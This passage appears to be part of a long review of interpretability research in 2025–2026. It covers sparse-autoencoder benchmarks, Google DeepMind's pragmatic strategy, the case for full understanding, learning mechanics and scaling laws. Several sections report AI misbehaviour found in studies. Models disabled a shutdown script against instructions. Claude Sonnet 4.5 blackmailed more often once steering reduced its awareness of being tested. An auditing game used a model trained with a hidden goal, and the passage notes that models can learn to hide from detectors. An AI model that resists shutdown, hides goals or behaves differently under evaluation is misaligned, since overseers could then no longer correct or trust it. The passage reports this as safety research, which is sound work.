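Researchers have a good defence for publishing chosen cases if they only want to show that something exists. One model that plans one rhyme is enough to show that language models can plan. Méloux and colleagues exempt exploratory work from their statistical framework because such work is meant to generate hypotheses, not test them. Olah and Jermyn extend the defence to intricate patterns with their idea of a "signal of structure".

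A single case still has to be real, and a long search makes that harder to establish. If one feature in 100 looks equally striking by accident, a search through 1,000 features should turn up about ten such accidents. Intervening on fresh examples helps, as in the rhyming study.

An existence proof also doesn't show how often a behavior occurs, and safety questions often concern frequency or absence. Suppose a researcher examines 100 randomly drawn prompts and never finds a model planning to deceive. If the model did so on 3% of such prompts, the researcher would still have about a 5% chance of finding no cases (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048). Even if the tool never misses a case, the result therefore rules out only rates above roughly 3%, which would be 30,000 answers a day for a model that gives a million.

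### Calls for standards

In 2026 several groups tried to turn these remedies into common practice. Barez and colleagues name cherry-picking and missing baselines among the field's current faults and want it to become a "cumulative scientific discipline". They propose to evaluate every method in five ways:

- whether its importance scores match the measured effects of interventions
- how much of the behavior its explanation covers
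- whether the findings survive new random seeds, settings and wordings
- whether the parts it identifies are necessary and sufficient for the behavior
- whether people can understand and use the result

Researchers would compare each method with simple alternatives, such as random directions and single neurons, and report all five results along with the failures.

Other proposals concern what researchers disclose. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, checked ten papers that made causal claims, and two people then coded a set of 30. They found no section in any of these papers stating the assumptions needed for the evidence to support the claim, and they want authors to list those assumptions and test at least one. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review by statisticians, suggests that their field could develop corrections for circuit studies that screen thousands of neurons. Lan and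 colleagues want a public platform for replications, criticisms and negative results that don't fit into papers. They draw partly on the minimum reporting rules that biologists adopted for experiments that measure many genes at once.

Current methods would struggle to meet such standards. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* rates four families of methods on whether their claims are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive, and none passes on all three. Sparse autoencoders fail on reproducibility. Attention maps, which show how much weight a model gives to each part of its input, fail on all three.

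Barez and colleagues concede that the full evaluation they propose may require too many resources for large studies and that some of its pass marks would be arbitrary. Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist could make a study look more rigorous than it is.

Tools judged by their usefulness still need these checks. A tool can beat guessing on a practical task and still do no better than it would on a random network, so Méloux and colleagues want engineers' benchmarks to include null models and margins of error too.

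## 2025 to 2026: Google DeepMind's turn to practical problems, and its critics

Engineers have little reason to look inside a network if they can do the same job more easily from outside. Stephen Casper complained in 2023 that interpretability researchers seldom compared the two approaches. In 2025 several groups did so on a large scale, and sparse autoencoders did worse in most of the comparisons. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. By the end of 2025 it had given up the goal of fully reverse-engineering networks and was urging other researchers to do the same.

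### Five hundred concepts

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests how well different methods detect a concept in a model's activations and steer the model towards it. It covers two layers in each of two Google models, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, with 500 concepts per layer, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. The concepts came from descriptions of features in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's collection of sparse autoencoders, so an autoencoder had supposedly already found each one.

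For each concept, a language model wrote 72 responses that mentioned it. Methods that need labelled examples learned from these and 72 ordinary responses. The detection test also included texts that used a related word in a different sense.

In the steering test, the model had to follow an everyday instruction while a method pushed it towards the concept. Another language model gave the response 0, 1 or 2 points each for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The researchers combined the points as follows:

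overall = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

A fluent response that follows the instruction but only partly includes the concept scores 3 / (1/1 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 1.5. A zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero, so a model that only repeats "Golden Gate Bridge" gets no credit.

The table gives averages over the four layers. The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it, so guessing would score 0.5.

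| Method | How it works | Detection | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Ask a model to rate the text, or tell the model to include the concept | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA | Retrain the model slightly on the examples | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Train one direction to do both jobs | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Mean difference | Subtract average activations without the concept from those with it | 0.942 | 0.239 |
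| Autoencoder, by description | Use the feature whose description names the concept | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder, by examples | Use the feature that best fits the labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | Train a classifier on the activations | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | Train a classifier on the words alone | 0.914 | not applicable |

Telling the model to include the concept steered it best, scoring about 0.7 on the smaller model and 1.07 on the larger one, while the autoencoders stayed below 0.2 on both. At detection, autoencoder features chosen by their descriptions did much worse than a program that counts words without using the model. Choosing the features with labelled examples closed most of that gap but did not improve steering. The linear probe was one of the best detectors but one of the worst ways to steer, which fits Sadeghi and Becker's finding that the two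 tasks favour different directions.

Wu and colleagues partly blame the descriptions, which tend to name particular words and miss more abstract ideas. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) tried better descriptions, using the topic tags, such as "baseball", that users add to their posts on the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. They matched features to the tags of the posts that activated them, kept the best 50 matches and chose a separate steering strength for each. These features steered Gemma 2 9B almost as well as LoRA, though not as well as prompting.

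So the autoencoders contain some good steering directions. The result is weaker evidence about ordinary features, because Jørgensen and Hansen had first screened out those that seemed unlikely to affect the model's output. They also thought the comparison with prompting was a little unfair, since Google had trained these models to follow instructions. That hardly matters to an engineer, because the models already have this training.

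### A toolkit with one more tool

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) chose a task on which autoencoders had a plausible advantage. An ordinary probe must learn a weight for each of thousands of activations, so with few training examples it may pick up accidental patterns. A probe that reads an autoencoder's output can use 16 or 128 features, each of which supposedly means something.

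The researchers collected 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline appeared on a newspaper's front page. They made the task harder by cutting the training data to as few as two examples, making one answer much rarer than the other, and corrupting up to half of the labels. In some tests, the new examples also differed in kind from the training examples, such as being in another language.

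The main test simulated an engineer who uses whichever of five standard methods does best on a small validation set, then measured whether adding autoencoder probes to the options improved the engineer's results on fresh data. With plenty of balanced data, the engineer picked an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average result got slightly worse. An extra option can hurt results because a method sometimes does best on the validation set by luck. The autoencoder probes brought no meaningful improvement when data were scarce or unbalanced, and they generally did worse than an ordinary probe with corrupted labels or unfamiliar examples.

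Such a probe can fail on translated text. One feature recognised English sentences containing "living room" almost perfectly, with a score of 0.99. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, its score fell to 0.64 because it did not respond to the French phrase at all.

Researchers at Anthropic had earlier reported a slight advantage for autoencoder probes. Their probes used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text, whereas Kantamneni and colleagues had used only the last token. When Kantamneni and colleagues copied Anthropic's approach on 60 datasets, autoencoder probes beat ordinary probes 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2%. But the ordinary probes still used only the last token. Once they could also use the whole text, the figure fell to 8.7%.

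Something similar happened when Kantamneni and colleagues used autoencoders to find errors in data. One feature seemed to detect ungrammatical sentences, and it often disagreed with the labels in a well-known grammar dataset. A majority vote of three language models marked 25% of a sample of 1,000 labels as wrong. The researchers later found that an ordinary probe could also identify the bad labels, although the single feature classified the mislabelled sentences considerably more accurately. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they called their results "substantially more negative" than those they had posted a few months earlier.

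### Harmful requests in disguise

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team published a similar result on a task closer to safety. They wanted a probe to recognise when a user was asking Gemma 2 9B for help with something harmful. Some requests included a jailbreak, wording intended to get past a model's safeguards. Other prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question.

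They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts, which included four kinds of jailbreak, and then tested them on 3,850 prompts from other sources, which included two kinds of jailbreak absent from the training set. They expected a probe with only a few meaningful features to do better on the unfamiliar prompts, because it would be less able to learn irrelevant details.

Instead, ordinary linear probes did better, with nearly perfect results on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. A probe with a single autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. A probe with about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat conversations closed about half the gap. An ordinary probe also did worse on unfamiliar prompts when it was given the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the real activations, so the autoencoder had probably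 discarded relevant information.

The autoencoders did help in one way, by revealing that harmful and harmless prompts in the original data had different formatting, such as a bracket at the end. Smith and colleagues removed these differences before the main comparison, and acknowledged that this may have helped the ordinary probes, which might otherwise have relied on them.

The team announced that it would give less priority to research on sparse autoencoders. The probing result alone would not have persuaded it, but other groups' studies of steering and probing had found similar failures. All of these studies relied mainly on Gemma Scope, so a defect in those autoencoders could have affected every study, as the shared fixative affected every preparation that showed a mesosome. However, Kantamneni and colleagues repeated their core results on a Llama model with autoencoders from a different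 group.

### Searching for a planted goal

Sam Marks, an interpretability researcher, doubted that these experiments tested autoencoders. He argued that even an autoencoder that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not yield probes that worked better on unfamiliar data. He also did not count a linear probe as interpretability if people only used its answers and never examined its direction, so in his view a better result from such a probe counted against interpretability in general. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the decision rested on many disappointments, and that if autoencoders were as good as people had hoped, "it really should not be this hard to find good use cases".

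Marks had led the work on hidden goals that supplied one of the better use cases for sparse autoencoders, the auditing game. One group of researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal, and other researchers, who did not know the goal, tried to discover it. The auditors also received a set of documents, including a small fraction of suspicious ones used to plant the goal. Google DeepMind's team listed extracting a hidden goal among the tasks for which sparse autoencoders had proved useful.

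Access to the training documents mattered a great deal. Marks later reported that semantic search, which finds documents by their meaning without using the model's activations, was a good baseline in the game. He concluded that training data were easier to understand without interpretability than he had realised, and that interpretability beats the alternatives on fewer tasks than he had thought. Auditors outside AI companies seldom see the training documents, so they would face a harder version of the game.

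Marks still saw a role for interpretability where no data can separate good reasoning from bad. His example was a classifier that reads people's biographies and relies on their gender as a shortcut. His group had found and removed the features connected with gender without using any examples labelled by gender. Here too, a simpler method, deleting gendered words from the text, later did well. Marks said this made him less confident that removing features would work on harder cases, but he maintained that almost no other kind of method could be applied to them.

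### Two cases for simple methods

In December 2025 Google DeepMind published its strategy statement, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team thought it had misjudged its progress in 2024 because it had measured how accurately autoencoders reconstructed activations with a given number of features. Nobody knew how small the error had to be for an autoencoder to be useful, but attempts to use autoencoders for specific tasks had quickly shown what they could and could not do.

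Under the statement's approach, researchers therefore name a distant goal, such as stopping future models from behaving differently when they are being tested, and then a proxy task on a current model. They should use a proxy task only if success on it would convince them that they were closer to the distant goal. Researchers who start from curiosity may extend their two weeks at most once without finding a proxy task. The final evidence should also make sense to people outside interpretability. For example, "Steering with this direction increases blackmail" is better evidence than "this feature appears to represent awareness of being tested".

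The DeepMind team's main example was Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its rate of misbehaviour in tests rose from 0% to roughly 8% after Jack Lindsey's team used steering to reduce its awareness of being tested. The alternative, building more realistic tests, is hard because the model can recognise text written by a language model. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the simple steering direction, despite years of work on them by many researchers. Lindsey's team got its result without a detailed account of how the model recognised a test.

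The direction itself could have contained something like malice, in which case the intervention created the misbehavior it appeared to reveal. This is a serious worry, because a strong push can produce a behavior without showing how the model normally produces it. Google DeepMind's team did not believe this had happened but called it an important possibility to check. Many other directions stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it misbehave. Picking whichever direction produces the most misbehavior would therefore be the wrong procedure, because the resulting figure would measure the search rather than the model.

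The second example, an experiment on shutdown, needed no access to activations. A model solving mathematics problems in a computer terminal learned that asking for the next problem would shut down the machine, and it could see the script that would do this. Models sometimes disabled the script, even when they were instructed to allow the shutdown.

The DeepMind team studied this behavior in Gemini 2.5 Pro. They first read the model's written reasoning, which showed confusion between two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown. The team then added a sentence to the prompt giving the shutdown absolute precedence, and the model complied every time. They stopped there because this simple method had answered the question.

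The success depended on written reasoning that reflected the real cause of the behavior, which researchers can't always assume. Palisade, another research group, also found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer instruction. Google DeepMind's researchers could only speculate about why, because they had no access to those models' internals.

### Newton's ten-year plan

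One reader of the statement objected that the most important discoveries come from open-ended curiosity. The reader argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted the uses of mechanics and evolution, and would have done worse work if they had considered only plans that might produce useful results within ten years. Another reader answered that the great majority of progress comes from small improvements, so people who think small improvements can reduce the danger from AI should generally prefer them.

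The Google DeepMind team had agreed that some researchers should follow their curiosity, though its members disagreed about how many. But they expected too many people to choose such work because it is enjoyable, and they described the two-week limit as a point at which to check progress and decide consciously whether to continue. The examples of Newton and Darwin are also chosen with hindsight, as they were in Orzel's defence of collecting.

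Estimates of how many people work in the field give some support to the team's view of it. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, said that hundreds of people work in mechanistic interpretability. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time researchers worked on pragmatic interpretability.

### The case for full understanding

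Leo Gao of OpenAI replied within days in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compared pragmatic methods to debugging a program by making it print messages, each of which gives a little information and may mislead. Full understanding would be like using a debugger, which can show at once that several assumptions were wrong. He also argued that future AI will differ from today's models, and that people who know why a safety method works have a better chance of noticing when it is about to fail.

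Gao argued that ambitious work does have a way to measure progress. A researcher could replace a model's activations with the values that an explanation predicts and see whether the model still works. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest tests of this kind, so researchers have to use weaker tests and make them stricter over time.

His evidence of progress was a comparison between two circuits. In 2022 researchers used a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads to explain how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. Each head contains 64 channels, so the circuit had at least 24 × 64 = 1,536 channels, and it left out the MLP layers. Gao's group at OpenAI explained behaviors of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. They also used a stricter test, replacing everything outside the circuit with its average value over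 general text.

The comparison favours the newer work more than it should, because Gao's group trained new models to be easy to interpret, whereas the 2022 researchers studied GPT-2 as it was. Gao admitted this but guessed that the approach could extend to existing models.

A commenter questioned the goal, arguing that a model absorbs much of the detail of the world, which is more than anyone can hold in mind. Answering even one question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the model. Also, when researchers switch off one part of a network, other parts may compensate, which makes the results of interventions hard to interpret. The commenter asked why the work should be called ambitious if Gao would settle for a good approximation.

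Another reader defended Gao, arguing that monitoring tools become less reliable with use. If developers train a model until a detector no longer flags a problem, the model may learn to hide what the detector is meant to find. Someone who understands the cause of a problem can correct it directly, and may be harder to fool. This seems the best argument for the ambitious program, although it assumes that researchers will gain that understanding in time to use it.

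### Doubts from both sides

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott rejected the entire approach in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (May 2025). They wrote that it had given no insight into AI behavior despite years of effort, and blamed "a flawed foundational assumption". The claim of no insight is too strong. The rhyming study, for example, revealed planning that the researchers had not expected.

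Potts, who had also helped write AxBench, answered sceptics differently, by listing cases in which interpretability had improved models. In 2013 two researchers designed an image classifier that was then the best of its kind, using a method for analysing a network's decisions. The discovery of induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text, later helped engineers design better alternatives to the transformer. These are real successes, but this list, too, leaves out the failures.

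An essayist objected from the opposite direction in 2026, arguing that research in pragmatic interpretability is judged by both understanding and results, and that results gradually replace understanding as the standard. On this view, researchers who study activations do extra work and then compete with people who don't, so only research that beats methods that take less work survives, whether or not it taught anyone anything.

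The essay's example was the natural-language autoencoder, one of the tools that Karvonen and colleagues had tested. Its developers warned that its descriptions might include things that aren't in the activations, and nobody can trace which part of an activation produced which part of the description. Such a tool might be useful without explaining anything.

Google DeepMind's statement partly answers the essayist's worry, because a proxy task can be a test of understanding, such as the auditing game or a prediction about what an intervention will do. The worry would then apply only to researchers who choose other tasks. But an employer or a funder can compare two detection rates more easily than two explanations, so the pressure the essay describes is likely to exist even if the strategy does not require it.

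### Curiosity first, tasks last

Google DeepMind also described the approach of Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic, which falls somewhere between the two programs. The team picks an interesting behavior and tries features, probes and steering until it finds something. Lindsey finds measurable tasks useful as a final check but is wary of using them earlier. The work on Sonnet 4.5 began when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards treating its situation as real use. When they tried it, the model blackmailed more often.

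Another project began with the question of what an AI assistant's character is. The researchers explored for a month or two without a clear goal, then found a single direction that seemed to represent the assistant. They asked only afterwards whether holding the model to that direction would make it harder to jailbreak. A two-week limit might have ended the project. Google DeepMind's team thought this freedom made sense for Lindsey's group, which can examine new models before almost anyone else and has a good sense of what is worth pursuing. The team did not think most researchers had those advantages.

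*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025), a reply to both Nanda and Gao, proposes training an AI assistant on many examples to predict a model's behavior from its activations. The first part of the assistant could pass only a short list of concepts to the second, so people could read the list. The assistant might then understand the whole model even if no person did. People would still have to check that the concepts mean what their labels suggest, a problem already found with autoencoder descriptions.

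### A scan for models

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, remained much more hopeful. In April 2025, a month after Google DeepMind's negative results, he called for more work on mechanistic interpretability, hoping for the equivalent of an MRI scan for AI within five to ten years. He also wanted to see inside models because the law requires explanations for some decisions, and because scientists often can't learn any biology from an AI's correct prediction about a protein.

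AxBench and the probing studies have less bearing on this goal than on steering or monitoring, because their researchers already knew which concept to look for. A doctor who orders a scan often does not. Autoencoders have done best at discovery, and even the teams that were disappointed by them used them to notice misleading brackets and bad labels. But both teams thought simpler methods could have found the same problems, so nobody has yet shown that a scan would reveal what a careful person with ordinary tools would miss.

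By then Nanda considered the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead", according to Wiblin's summary of their interview. By December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team had also moved towards safety work with nearer-term results.

Google DeepMind's team had given the errors in autoencoders' reconstructions as one reason why complete reverse-engineering looked out of reach. The studies of neurons that Goodfire and Anthropic published in November 2026 offer the ambitious program a way around this obstacle, because reading neurons directly requires no reconstruction. Self-repair and the sheer number of neurons remain obstacles, and Gao's strictest tests would also apply to an explanation built from neurons.

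## 2026: a proposed mechanics of learning

A large model has too many neurons for anyone to explain them one at a time. In April 2026, Simon and colleagues argued that a theory of neural networks, which they named learning mechanics, can work at a coarser level, as the gas laws do. Just as classical mechanics describes how forces move objects through space, learning mechanics describes how gradients move a network through the space of possible weights until it settles where the loss is low.

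In this proposed division of labour, learning mechanics is the physics, mechanistic interpretability is the biology, and research on a model's abilities, personality and goals is the psychology. Physicists studied learning machines long before this proposal. In 1982 John Hopfield published a network that retrieves memories by settling into a stable state, much as a magnet does. He and Geoffrey Hinton shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics.

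### Where simple mathematics already works

Simon and colleagues offer five lines of evidence that such a theory is emerging. One is that researchers can solve some simplified networks exactly. If a network has no max step, it only multiplies and adds, yet its training is still complicated because the weights multiply one another. The smallest example has two weights in a row, a and b, which together must learn to multiply the input by σ. Suppose that a and b start out equal and small, that the loss is ½(σ − ab)², and that the steps are tiny. The product s = ab then obeys:

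ds/dt = 2s(σ − s)

While s is small it grows in proportion to itself, so at first it barely changes. Then it rises quickly and levels off at σ. Starting from 0.001, s reaches half its final value at time 1.04 if σ is 4, but only at 3.45 if σ is 1. In 2014 Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed that, given suitable starting weights and uncorrelated inputs, a larger network of this type learns each pattern in its data according to a separate copy of this equation, so it learns the strongest patterns first. Ordinary networks also tend to learn simple functions before complicated ones, although nobody has derived this for them in general.

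Other theorists imagine a network with infinitely many neurons in each layer, as physicists imagine a gas with infinitely many molecules. The result depends on how much the network scales down its output. If it divides by the square root of the width, the weights and activations hardly move during training, and the loss falls through a vast number of tiny changes. Theorists call this the lazy regime. If it divides by the width, the weights have to move much further, and the network enters a rich regime in which its activations adapt to the data. Training can create features only in the rich regime. Researchers can see both regimes in one small network with 200 neurons by changing a multiplier on its output.

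The third line of evidence consists of empirical laws, formulas found to fit measurements before anyone can explain why. Besides the scaling laws described below, Simon and colleagues cite a law about sharpness, the curvature of the loss around the current weights. On a bowl-shaped loss ½hw², where h is the sharpness, one training step with step size η turns w into (1 − ηh)w. If h is greater than 2/η, each step overshoots the bottom by more than the last, and training should diverge. In networks that train on all their data at every step, sharpness typically climbs to about 2/η, or 200 when η = 0.01, and then hovers there. It hovers because overshooting pushes the weights towards flatter regions, but theorists can't yet explain why it climbs in realistic networks.

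The remaining evidence concerns training settings (hyperparameters) and universality. Doubling the step size (learning rate) and the number of examples per step, while halving the number of steps, leaves the course of training nearly the same for the simplest training method. On universality, Simon and colleagues cite the converging representations of vision and language models, with the caveat that the result depends on the measure of similarity. They also cite image generators of different designs that produced nearly identical pictures from the same random noise.

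Much of this work rests on a belief that Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis. On this view, a real network approximates an infinite one, much as a weather simulation on a grid approximates continuous air. Finite size should then save money but make the network worse. Finding some other benefit that only finite networks have would refute the hypothesis.

### Scaling laws

The best-known law relates a model's loss to the resources that went into training it. Jared Kaplan and colleagues reported in 2020 that the loss of language models falls as a power of the amount of computation, the amount of data or the number of weights. For computation C, a common form is:

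L(C) = L∞ + A × C^(−α)

L∞ is the loss that no amount of computation would remove, because text is partly unpredictable. The rest is the reducible loss. A is a constant, and the exponent α sets how fast the reducible loss shrinks. If α is 0.05, ten times the computation cuts the reducible loss by about 11%, since 10^(−0.05) ≈ 0.89. A hundred times the computation cuts it by about 21%. Halving it would take 2^20 times the computation, or roughly a million times.

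The formula is useful because engineers can fit it to small training runs and use it to forecast the loss of a larger one. If runs with 1, 10 and 100 units of computation have reducible losses of 1.00, 0.89 and 0.79, the forecast for 1,000 units is 0.71, which engineers can check by doing the larger run. A company can also use such fits to decide how to divide its computation between a bigger model and more text. Templeton and colleagues planned their sparse autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet in a similar way.

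Nobody can yet calculate the exponent in advance. Simon and colleagues list candidate explanations based on superposition, the geometry of the data and the structure of the tasks, and they think the architecture and training method may matter too. Eric Michaud, one of the fourteen, had worked on an explanation based on task structure. If predicting text takes many separate skills, the k-th most common skill comes up in proportion to k^(−1−α), and a network learns the most common skills first, then after it has learned n skills, the total frequency of the ones it lacks is roughly proportional to n^(−α). If n also grows in proportion to computation, the loss follows a power law. The smooth curve would then be the sum of many small, sudden improvements.

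In this account, the exponent is a property of the data. Predicting it would require counting the skills in a body of text without first looking at the loss curve, and nobody has a list of those skills. Simon and colleagues consider predicting the exponents the decisive test for any theory of scaling. A reviewer who works on learning mechanics agreed that it would be a strong test, because a single number has to reflect the data, the architecture and the training method.

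### Tuning a small model to train a large one

The clearest practical success concerns the learning rate. Training is slow if the rate is too low and unstable if it is too high. The best value usually falls as a network gets wider, so engineers can't simply reuse the value that worked best on a small model.

Suppose a neuron computes a weighted sum of n inputs, each of about size 1, and its starting weights are random with a typical size of 1/√n. Positive and negative terms partly cancel, so the total is typically about √n × 1/√n = 1 at any width. Training changes the weights in a coordinated way, so their effects on the total can add up instead of cancelling. With Adam, a popular training method, each weight moves by roughly the learning rate η in one step, whatever the size of its gradient. One step can therefore change the neuron's total by as much as n × η. At a learning rate of 0.001,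 that is 1 for a neuron with 1,000 inputs but 8 for one with 8,000, which is much larger than the original total.

The remedy is to let the learning rate depend on width:

η = η₀ × width^c

Engineers tune η₀, and theorists calculate the exponent c. In the example c is −1, so the wider network needs a learning rate of 0.000125. Greg Yang and colleagues worked out how the learning rates, starting weights and output should scale so that the activations keep changing by a sensible amount as the width goes to infinity. They called the result the Maximal Update Parametrization, or μP. In 2022 they trained transformers of several widths on text from Wikipedia. The best learning rate fell as the models grew with the standard settings, but stayed nearly constant with μP.

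For a fixed amount of text, the computation needed to train a model grows roughly with the square of its width, so a model one-eighth as wide needs about 1/64 as much. Trying 20 learning rates on the smaller model takes about a third of the computation of a single full-size run.

The theory assumes infinite width, but real models are much narrower than they would need to be, given the size of their training data, for that assumption to be safe. Later studies found that a few statistics of the network settle quickly as it widens, which may be why the method works so well in practice. Another, more sceptical reviewer of the proposal acknowledged this success but pointed out that engineers could have found such rules by experiment or with a simple toy model. The arithmetic above gives that view some support. Engineers who train large models had also told the reviewer that academic theories of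 this kind had not helped them.

Simon and colleagues set seven requirements for a mature theory, and neither result meets all of them yet.

| Requirement | What it asks of the theory | Scaling laws | Learning-rate transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental | Derive results from the equations of training | No, people fit them to measurements | Yes, for infinite width |
| Mathematical | Make exact statements about quantities | Yes | Yes |
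| Predictive | Pass simple, repeatable experiments | Yes, if architecture and data stay the same | Yes, across the widths tested |
| Comprehensive | Cover training, representations and final weights together | No, only the loss | Partly, since it also describes how much activations change |
| Intuitive | Make the behavior seem less mysterious | Only partly, since nobody knows where the exponent comes from | Yes, because random weights cancel and updates add up |
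| Useful | Help people build and check models | Yes, for planning large runs | Yes, for saving computation |
| Humble | State where it stops working | Only if people say which kind of model a fit covers | Partly, since its accuracy at ordinary widths is not fully understood |

### A sevenfold acceleration

In November 2026, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, put the scaling laws to a public test by releasing the company's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any later training. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed pretraining loss as a measure that AI companies could share when they set safety standards.

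Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains how the loss is calculated with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Given the first three words, the model assigns a probability to "chocolate". The loss is the average of −ln(probability) over the tokens in a test text. For its test text, OpenAI used a fixed set of its own code.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, Jean-Stanislas Denain and Tom Cunningham of METR, which evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the pretraining losses of 13 OpenAI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. A fall of 0.156 means the model assigns a probability about 17% higher, on a geometric average, to the correct next token.

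Under the power law, we would expect the opposite. If the reducible loss is 0.40, the exponent is 0.05 and computation grows fourfold every year, each year removes about 6.7% of what is left. The loss then falls by 0.027 in the first year, 0.025 in the second and 0.023 in the third. For the loss to fall seven times as fast with the same exponent, computation would have to grow by 4⁷, or about 16,000 times, in a year, which is faster than any company can build data centres.

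However, the law relates loss to computation, whereas OpenAI's chart relates it to dates. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. One explanation for the later jump is that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining during those years. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the company fixed the problem around March 2026, applied two years of accumulated research at once and then used idle computing power. gw does not treat this as certain, but criticises METR for leaving out the ordinary explanation against which others should be judged.

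This account makes the numbers much less extreme. If effective computation grew only 1.5-fold a year during the stall, a sevenfold speed-up requires growth of about 17-fold a year (1.5⁷), and only while the backlog lasts. Effective computation counts better methods as well as more hardware. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the computation needed to reach a given ability falls several-fold each year, though some estimates could change almost tenfold under different assumptions.

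Most of that saving may come from data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using the published methods and text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better text cut the computation needed by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Such small experiments may miss some gains because certain methods help more as training runs grow, as Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* Such methods would change the slope of the curve as well as its height.

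The sudden bend could also come partly from how loss was measured. Mowshowitz mentions that OpenAI changed how its models cut text into tokens, and that the chart may not correct for this. If a passage's total loss is 500, the average loss per token is 0.50 over 1,000 tokens but 0.56 over 900. OpenAI acknowledged that its test set was small, and the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve was an artifact, though Mowshowitz doubts that it was. A model could also improve on code faster than on other text if developers put more code in its training data.

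The scaling law only covers models with the same basic design and data, so the acceleration does not break it, but does show how narrow that range is. A company that keeps changing its data and methods moves from one curve to another, and the law can't predict when it will find a better one. Defenders of the law might also explain away every exception as a new recipe. To avoid this, a researcher could fix the recipe in advance, use it to train models of several sizes and check whether the losses stay on one line. OpenAI's chart can't settle this because it has no axis for computation. Raschka asked for a version that does.

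The law also covers only part of what makes a model capable. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on an index of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Kaplan, by 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve in reply to OpenAI's. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, says that loss can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining but leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows.

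### Phase transitions, embryos and the spread of traits

Some researchers look for laws of training in order to explain what forms inside a particular model. Many of them use singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which many different settings of the weights give the same answers. The theory measures how precisely the weights must be set to reach a low loss. For a loss of w₁² + w₂², the region where the loss is below a small number ε is a circle with area πε, so it shrinks in proportion to ε. For (w₁w₂)², the region is a cross along the two axes and shrinks more slowly, roughly in proportion to √ε. The exponent of ε, called the learning coefficient λ, is 1 in the first case and ½ in the second, and solutions with a lower λ are easier to reach.

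A learner that weighs every setting of the weights by how well it fits n examples will prefer the type of solution with the lowest value of:

F = nL + λ ln n

Suppose one type has a loss of 0.010 and λ = 10, and another has a loss of 0.005 and λ = 50. With 10,000 examples, the learner favors the first type because its F is lower, at 192 compared with 511. With 100,000 examples, it favors the second, whose F is 1,076 compared with 1,115. The learner switches abruptly at about 91,000 examples, much as water freezes at a particular temperature. Gradient descent follows a single path instead of weighing every setting in this way, so researchers have to check by experiment whether real networks switch at the same point as an ideal learner.

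Developmental interpretability, the research programme that grew from this idea, shares tools with physics and subject matter with biology. *Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines the two. The researchers borrowed susceptibility from physics, where it measures, for example, how strongly a magnet responds to a weak field. They measured how parts of a network respond to a slight change in the data. They then used a program called UMAP to plot tokens with similar responses near each other in two dimensions, and repeated this throughout training.

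A shape with a recognisable "body plan" gradually appeared. It included the induction heads that interpretability researchers already knew and a previously unknown structure for counting spaces, which the researchers called a fin. *Interpretability through two lenses* describes the picture as embryo-like and says it attracted a lot of attention. The outline is weak evidence, because UMAP distorts distances to fit many dimensions into two. The structure for counting spaces is better evidence, because an intervention could test whether the model uses it.

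Reinforcement learning still needs its own laws, such as one that explains why particular traits spread during this stage of training. One hypothesis is that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward for its own sake.

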